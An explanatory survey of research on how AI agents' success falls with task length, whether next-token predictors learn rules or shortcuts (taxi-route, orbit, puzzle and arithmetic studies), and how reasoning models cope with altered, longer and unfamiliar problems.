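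The newest models still do worse on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that runs a 3D world in which one mechanical event has to set off the next. On tasks of 13 steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the latter running inside Anthropic's coding tool, each scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. Astra's score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. A lower total score on long tasks does not show that errors become more frequent as a task proceeds, because a constant error rate would also lower it.

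### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

Most work does not divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR ran agents on tasks of many lengths and fitted a curve to their success rates. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of one hour means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, however long the agent takes.

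Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If t is the length of the task and h the 50 per cent horizon, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It would hold if a task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them ended the attempt. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99 per cent horizon about one seventieth of it.

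| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 estimate | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord considered 0.25 close enough, given how noisy the data were. METR's December 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are much further off. The model's 50 per cent horizon was nearly five hours, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take people that long. With a constant failure rate, it should then succeed on 94 per cent of 27-minute tasks, but the fitted figure was 80 per cent, so it failed about three times as often as predicted.

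In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is 0.15 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was only 0.09. Ord was puzzled that this model's k was no lower than that of other agents, and thought noise might be the cause.

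### What the mismatch means

A curve of this kind can fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 2 per hour. The agent then completes 90 per cent of the easier one-hour tasks and 14 per cent of the harder ones, or 52 per cent overall. For two-hour tasks, the figures are 82, 2 and 42 per cent. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the overall figure would drop from 52 to 27 per cent. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. The 80 per cent horizon in this example is 0.21 times the 50 per cent horizon. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

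Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's fitted curves can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but shows that repeated runs of the same task might. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task, because either way it must get through two hours without failing. This is still true when averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the single task that the agent completes as often as it succeeds in both runs is more than twice as long as the repeated task, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

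In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of falling failure rates, and the results for five leading models in the older data pointed to rising rates. In the newer data, that result disappeared for tasks on which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would need. Zhao adds that difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. The calculation also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and the work is a preprint by a single author who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics. The work gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall within a task, but it is weak evidence that they rise.

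The measurements themselves may explain part of the mismatch. The two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the same set of tasks, but one ratio is below 0.32 and the other is above it. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 predates METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. A small change in an agent's success rate could therefore move its 80 per cent horizon a long way within that range, which includes 27 minutes.

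The data are consistent with many small chances of failure, but they don't support a single fixed failure rate for each agent. LeCun's formula is still a reasonable first guess for a chain of unchecked steps if the engineer measures the error rate on long runs. A rate measured on short runs may leave out errors caused by earlier errors.

### The latest horizons

Horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's current estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, as about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. METR also cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it adds some models to its list late or not at all, so a missing model may well have a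 longer horizon than any listed.

These figures are based on few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which inflates the longest horizons.

For anyone who needs high reliability, how the success rate falls with task length matters more than the 50 per cent horizon. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, its 99 per cent horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant failure rate, but 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. METR reported in a 2025 paper that its data were too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95 per cent.

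## Whether next-token predictors learn rules or collections of shortcuts

When a model loses track of a running total, it may have learned how to add and then made a mistake, or it may never have learned addition as a rule. A second attempt can correct a mistake but won't teach the model a rule it never learned. People who call language models "just next-token predictors" usually mean that the models haven't learned the rules.

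### The argument over "just" predicting

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, quotes his 2012 complaint that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and argues that reasoning is still a core problem. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, argues that a chain of thought only sounds like reasoning and is "still just next-token prediction dressed up". Yann LeCun also has doubts about systems trained on language alone. On this view, models match patterns in their training data and fail on problems that don't resemble those patterns.

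By contrast, Ilya Sutskever argues that predicting text well requires learning about the world it describes. If a page lists twelve prices and then the word "Total", the surest way to predict the next token is to add the prices. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the related point that a training objective does not determine what kind of system training produces. Similarly, natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction but still produced brains that can prove theorems.

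These replies show that "it only predicts the next token" is a bad argument about what a model can't do, but not that any particular model has learned the rules. A model needs to represent the source of its text only as far as this lowers its loss, so a model trained on web pages might add short lists of prices correctly and guess the totals of long ones.

The people in this debate don't form two clear camps either. Marcus now counts Sutskever among the sceptics. Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the review of reasoning failures that Nanni discussed, told Live Science that neural networks are clearly part of the route to human-level AI, but that scaling alone probably won't remove all the failures.

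Impressive results support both sides, so they can't settle whether models learn rules or shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites both a report by Apple researchers that reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions and the gold medals that such models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Better evidence comes from small worlds whose rules researchers know exactly, and from the activity inside models.

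### Legal turns and an impossible map

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, played until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

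Their own test uses an idea from the theory of formal languages. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position have exactly the same legal continuations, while two that lead to different positions differ in at least one. A model that has learned the rules should reproduce both patterns.

The researchers applied this to taxi rides in Manhattan, which they treated as a network of 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" shortest paths), and random walks. They trained Transformers from scratch on each set. Nearly 100 per cent of the models' top-ranked turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

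But the models often treated two routes to the same place differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models trained on shortest paths, noisy shortest paths and random walks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. They then took correct routes, added errors at the same rate as the model's, and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors could not explain the flaws in the model's map.

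The researchers tested the practical effect of this by adding detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
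| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Training data made up only of efficient routes contains almost no examples of a taxi in the wrong place, whereas random walks pass through many unusual places. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after moves were forced on it, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

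Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models of the time on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole seating plan. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on this consistency test.

### The map inside the taxi model

The conclusion that the random-walk model had no coherent map now looks mistaken. In the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the model's internal activity for each intersection, then used these averages to work out the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. Given the model's activity and a legal turn, a simple classifier also predicted the next intersection correctly in 89 per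 cent of cases.

A network may not use information that researchers can read out of it, so the researchers also changed that information. They replaced the signal for the taxi's position with the signal for a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. With signals for random intersections, the figure was 8 per cent. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination. When they set it to north or south, the taxi went that way.

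The model produces illegal turns because it can misidentify the taxi's position on this map. It stores the signals for 4,516 intersections in superposition, so they overlap. On rides like those in training, the signal for the true position is usually by far the strongest. But when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, that signal weakens sharply, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. These conditions occurred in 0.1 per cent of cases on rides like those in training, but in 5.4 per cent of cases in the test that produced the impossible map.

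Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate with hostile detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either the repair was too crude or the model has another fault as well.

A model of the same size and design, trained on noisy shortest paths, had a much worse map. It passed the 90 per cent mark for only 17 per cent of intersections, and the classifier found the right next intersection 12 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues had read the position correctly in 92 per cent of examples from a model of this kind, but they used a different method, and busy intersections may dominate an average over examples. The random-walk model also trained on about three times as many routes (91 million against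 31 million), so the variety of its routes may not be the only reason for its better map.

The network's design and the exact training objective also affect what a model learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that adding layers helped small taxi models substantially, while widening the layers had almost no effect. The paper's method trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small models trained on random walks, this method raised the classifier's score on streets from 82 to 95 per cent.

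### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model may represent its world well enough for the task it was trained on but not for a related one. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from their geometry. Isaac Newton's laws explained those paths and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Transformer that could predict planets' paths had also learned Newton's laws.

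They trained it on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in unfamiliar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that it accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it a little further to give the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used software to find a formula that fitted the predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions yielded Newton's law every time.

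The test is partly unfair because the gravitational force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun barely does. A model can therefore predict orbits very accurately without using the planet's mass. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas omit distance, which a model can calculate from the positions it receives.

The way those positions were encoded may be a better explanation. The researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that Transformers can learn a Newtonian model without having the law of gravity built in, if they have a few general biases, including a preference for smoothness in space and for relying on recent observations. If that is right, the orbit result is evidence about one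 network design and one way of encoding the data, not about prediction in general.

The design of the network also mattered in a much simpler setting. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on moves along a line with five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then trained each network on small new tasks and scored it from 0 to 1 on how similarly it treated sequences that end in the same position. The Transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78.

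Their Othello models suggest that next-token training rewards a model for tracking which moves are legal, even if it gets the board wrong. When the researchers trained these models to reproduce the board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the right set of moves. Two positions with the same legal moves can call for much the same prediction, so telling them apart does little to improve the model's immediate prediction. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same exits tended to have similar signals. This grouping was useful because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. The taxi model also had a detailed map.

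### A puzzle solver that can't recognise a solved puzzle

Bhatia's small model of the 15-puzzle, which solved almost every random board but failed when the board was one move from completion, is easier to analyze. Each of its training texts lists the 16 squares of a starting board, then the number of the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop. Another program, the teacher, worked out the solutions.

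By any ordinary standard, the model had learned how to solve the puzzle. On 3,000 new boards, it made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996, solved two by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, since it trained on only a million of over ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was already in order, where the right response is to write a full stop. The model made a few moves and lost. It had been trained on a million examples of the right response, because every training solution reaches the ordered board just before its full stop, and it writes the full stop correctly at the end of nearly every solution of its own. But its training data almost certainly had no text that started with an ordered board.

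A text that begins with the ordered board and a text that reaches the same board after 80 moves should continue in the same way, but the model continues them differently. Vafa and colleagues' taxi test checks for this inconsistency. The model seems to have learned a procedure that works from the openings it knows, without learning that only the current board matters.

### Arithmetic and rhyme in language models

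All of these models are small and specialized. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four openly available general-purpose language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. The researchers gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and traced which neurons (the network's individual units) affected the answer.

The researchers found that the model did arithmetic with what they call a bag of heuristics, rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most answers right, and 91 per cent of these neurons responded to a pattern that a person could name. One neuron, for example, became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely. If a second neuron did the same for answers ending in 8 and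 a third for answers between 140 and 165, then 158 would be the only answer that all three made more likely, even though none of them could compute 226 − 68 alone.

When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, confirming that the neurons mattered. Accuracy did not fall to zero because other patterns still supported the right answer. The model's ordinary mistakes came from the relevant neurons giving the right answer slightly less total support, not from a shortage of such neurons.

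This is good evidence for the pattern-matching view, but only for a narrow kind of task. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and Llama 3 8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The line between rules and heuristics is also less sharp than the debate suggests, because enough overlapping patterns can give the right answer to every sum within a certain range. But unlike the method children learn at school, these patterns don't automatically extend to longer numbers.

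A network can fail to learn a procedure that it is capable of carrying out. Kishor Alo's *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, an article in a Bengali magazine, describes work by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues on multiplying four-digit numbers. Models with ordinary training got fewer than 1 per cent of the answers right. When the researchers also trained a model to keep track of the running sum at each step, it got 99 per cent right. The models with ordinary training had reached a poor solution that small adjustments could not improve.

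Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) supports the view that next-token predictors learn more than shortcuts. The company's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the next line, they detected activity for the word "rabbit", which the model then used to end the line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had picked a rhyme in advance and written towards it, even though it generated text one token at a time.

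Small Transformers failed to learn this kind of planning on star-shaped graphs. The difference may arise because verse offers many short, easy cases to learn from, which Frydenlund thought the original graphs lacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the result does not show that next-token prediction alone taught it to plan.

### What the objective allows

The random-walk taxi model is the clearest evidence that next-token prediction can produce a good internal model. It was trained only on prediction, and editing its internal map changed its behaviour to match. This refutes the claim that a next-token predictor can never learn more than surface patterns. The rhyming result and the working models of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra built are weaker evidence about prediction itself, because they come from language models that had much other training.

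The taxi models trained on shortest paths, the orbit model and the puzzle solver show that a system can predict very well without forming such a model. All of them scored almost perfectly on data like their training data, and, as with the copies of BERT, those scores did not reveal their failures elsewhere. The taxi comparison suggests that the variety of the training data strongly affects whether a model learns the map. This favours large language models, whose training text is far more varied than a set of efficient taxi routes, but it also means that the same model may learn rules in some subjects and shortcuts in others.

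The taxi model was unreliable even with a faithful map, because it lost track of its position on long rides of a kind that was rare in its training data. An engineer who finds that a system has a good internal model of a task therefore still needs to test it with detours, unusual starting points and cases that seem too easy to need testing.

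## How reasoning models fare on altered, harder and new problems

Many of the models found to rely on shortcuts had to answer immediately. A chain of thought lets a model carry out a procedure step by step, so reasoning models might avoid some of those failures. Researchers have tested reasoning models by changing details that shouldn't matter, making familiar problems longer, and setting kinds of problems that were probably not in their training data. Models that did well on one of these tests have not always done well on the others.

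### The same problem with different details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team at Apple, took 100 grade-school word problems for *GSM-Symbolic* and turned them into templates, so that software could fill in new names and numbers. The strongest models lost only a few points on the new versions. Small drops like these are hard to interpret, because a score on n questions has a standard error of

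√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the model's true accuracy. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the standard error on 100 questions is 3 points. Its scores on two different sets of 100 can therefore easily differ by 8 points through chance alone.

Irrelevant details reduced accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding a single clause of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, far too much to be noise.

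*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems. A language model generated altered versions, and automatic checks removed those that changed the numbers or the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighted towards versions in which more of the text had changed. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, GPT-4o mini is an older and weaker OpenAI model, and Phi-4-mini is a small Microsoft model that can run on a local computer.

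| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Long but unnecessary background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Contradictory instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The first three kinds of change made no clear difference to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A gap of one or two points means little, since all the versions derive from only 100 problems. Phi-4-mini scored five points higher with the extra background, perhaps because more versions of the easier problems passed the checks. GPT-4o mini's 21-point drop with irrelevant sentences is much too large to explain in either of these ways. The new sentences may have been less misleading than the five small kiwis, so the table doesn't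 prove that the stronger models would pass the 2024 test.

#### One family puzzle

A simpler test uses a single question. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) varied only the numbers of brothers and sisters, which never exceeded seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

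GPT-4 answered one version of the question correctly almost every time and another almost never. The researchers tried each version 60 times for this comparison, which gives a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The average over four versions, 48 per cent, doesn't show this difference. Asking the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not have corrected the errors on the hard versions, because the most common answer to those was wrong.

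The researchers then kept the opening sentence and changed the question. The models could say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total, and the large swings in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is an especially good control because its answer is the same as in the original puzzle. The models could therefore read the numbers, handle family relations and add one, but they failed when they had to combine these steps from the brother's point of view.

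Claude 3.5 Sonnet's later success on the puzzle may have been misleading. Anthropic released the model a month after the puzzle became public, and it solved the puzzle nearly every time. On an unpublished version that featured both Alice and her brother Bob, its accuracy fell sharply. To see whether leaked test questions could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct, but still did badly on the version with Bob. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude was trained on the puzzle.

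To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used newer versions of the puzzle, including one that replaces siblings with male and female friends. The table compares the models' accuracy on this puzzle with their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
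| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did far better on average than ordinary language models, the largest of which scored below 20 per cent on the newer puzzles. But most reasoning models' scores still swung widely when only the numbers in a puzzle changed. The first and last models in the table are the same size, come from Alibaba's Qwen family and learned to reason by imitating written chains of thought, yet one solved most of the puzzles and the other almost none. A chain of thought therefore does not by itself make a model robust. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 per cent, and their scores varied little. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that those two had trained on similar puzzles, and they tested no models newer than mid-2025.

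#### Typos and stray characters

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested changes that users might make to questions by accident. They added typos, deleted minor words, put quotation marks or blank lines around questions, and had a language model reword them. Reviewers judged that 99.8 per cent of the altered questions they checked still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

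| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Characters around the question | Added personas or emotional phrases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models handled stray characters much better than smaller ones did, but not misspelt or missing words, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance nearly as much as Llama 3.3 70B's. This fits the earlier point that a typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

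Picking the most harmful change makes the drops look larger than those a typical user would see. Even if several changes have no real effect, the lowest of their scores will usually fall below the original score by chance. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points across three kinds of damage to words, less than half the figure in the table.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's answers into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

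variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A model with 50 per cent accuracy might get the same half of the questions right whatever the wording, in which case all the variation in its results is between questions. It might instead get every question right in half of the wordings, in which case all the variation is within questions. The share within questions was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so this share includes ordinary randomness and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

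A chain of thought made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly more robust, since its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. These results matter most to the many developers who turn reasoning down to save money.

### The same rule in a longer problem

Long multiplication uses the same rule however many digits the numbers have. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether language models learn such rules. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. A model that the researchers trained specifically on multiplication did very well on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They argued that Transformers solve such problems by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training, which works less well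 as the number of pieces grows.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, ran a similar test on reasoning models. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero as the stacks grew. Near the size where this happened, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. This decline was the most surprising result, and some commentators took it as proof that the models did not really reason.

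The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of reasoning with many disks, because solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly but writes each move correctly only 99.9 per cent of the time, and needs ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
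| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

Alex Lawsen made the point about length in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A model limited to 64,000 tokens of output can't list the moves for 15 disks, regardless of its ability to solve the puzzle. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers can't all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the study counted models' failures on these puzzles against them.

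These objections invalidate the most dramatic results but not all of them. The models were already failing at about ten disks, where the solution would have fitted within the token limit. Accumulated slips may account for that, as the table suggests, and Nezhurina and colleagues make the related criticism that such puzzles get longer as they get harder. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it solved Hanoi puzzles that take many more. Neither the token limit nor the length of the solution explains this. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this another case of a model applying a familiar method to an unfamiliar version of a problem.

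The length of the tasks that models can complete has also grown quickly. In Sinha and colleagues' test of running sums, GPT-5 completed more than 2,000 additions in one answer, about twice the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Additions differ from Hanoi moves, but a collapse at one length in early 2025 clearly doesn't show a permanent limit.

### Chains of thought that hide a shortcut

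Training a small model from scratch lets researchers tell whether it fails on longer problems because it makes slips or because it learned the wrong rule. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using short strings of letters and two operations, one that shifted the letters along the alphabet and one that rotated their positions. The models wrote correct steps for combinations of operations like those in training. When the researchers changed the combination or the length of the string, the models often wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new type of problem fixed the failure, but only for that type.

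Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Their models evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. To square 4, a model needs only the 4. With an ordinary chain of thought, it also sees all the earlier text, including other subproblems and their results, any of which may happen to predict the answer in training.

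The researchers compared this with a recursive model, which opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. Both used the same six-layer Transformer and learned from the same calculations. Both were nearly perfect on new problems of the length used in training. The table shows their accuracy on calculations longer than any in training, where random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

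| Length, relative to the longest in training | Full chain of thought | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the ordinary model had learned a shortcut. The model had to read text at positions beyond any it had seen in training, which can cause a Transformer to make errors even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. The recursive model usually avoided this problem because each of its contexts was short. Its accuracy fell in the last row, where some individual subproblems were longer than any in training.

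A further experiment is more conclusive because the format of the problems stayed the same. The researchers arranged the training data so that an obvious clue always matched the right answer, then broke the link in the test. In one case the clue was a number that an earlier subproblem had returned. The ordinary model scored 100 per cent while the link held and 7.0 per cent after it was broken, and it copied the number on 92.7 per cent of the test problems. The recursive model had no access to the clue and scored 87.3 per cent. In five other arrangements, the ordinary model fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent, while the recursive model stayed at or above 86 per cent.

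#### Why simplicity doesn't protect the model

One might expect a learner to be safe if it prefers the simplest rule that fits its data. Yang and colleagues start from a standard theorem that supports this hope. If a rule takes L bits to describe and fits n random training examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples therefore has an error rate of at most about 0.7 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. But the guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution, and a rule can be simple because it omits what matters elsewhere. Suppose a model must recognise strings in which some zeros precede an equal number of ones, but trains only on strings of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so memorising them may take fewer bits than learning to count.

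A full chain of thought gives the model more text from which to build such a rule. The model may find a rule that uses the whole text and is shorter than any rule that uses only the current subproblem. It has then learned where the answer tends to appear rather than how to work it out, and Yang and colleagues prove that it must get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

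The theorem assumes a learner that always picks the shortest rule, which real training does only roughly. The researchers also planted the clues, so the experiment doesn't show how often large reasoning models rely on such text. The experiment does give a practical reason to run a self-contained subtask in a separate context, as some agent software already does. The benefit depends on dividing the task well, because a subtask can't be solved in isolation if it depends on something the model learned elsewhere.

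### Games without instructions

All these tests include the rules of each problem, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does not. It is a collection of turn-based games from a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and later levels add new rules. People with no special training can solve all the games.

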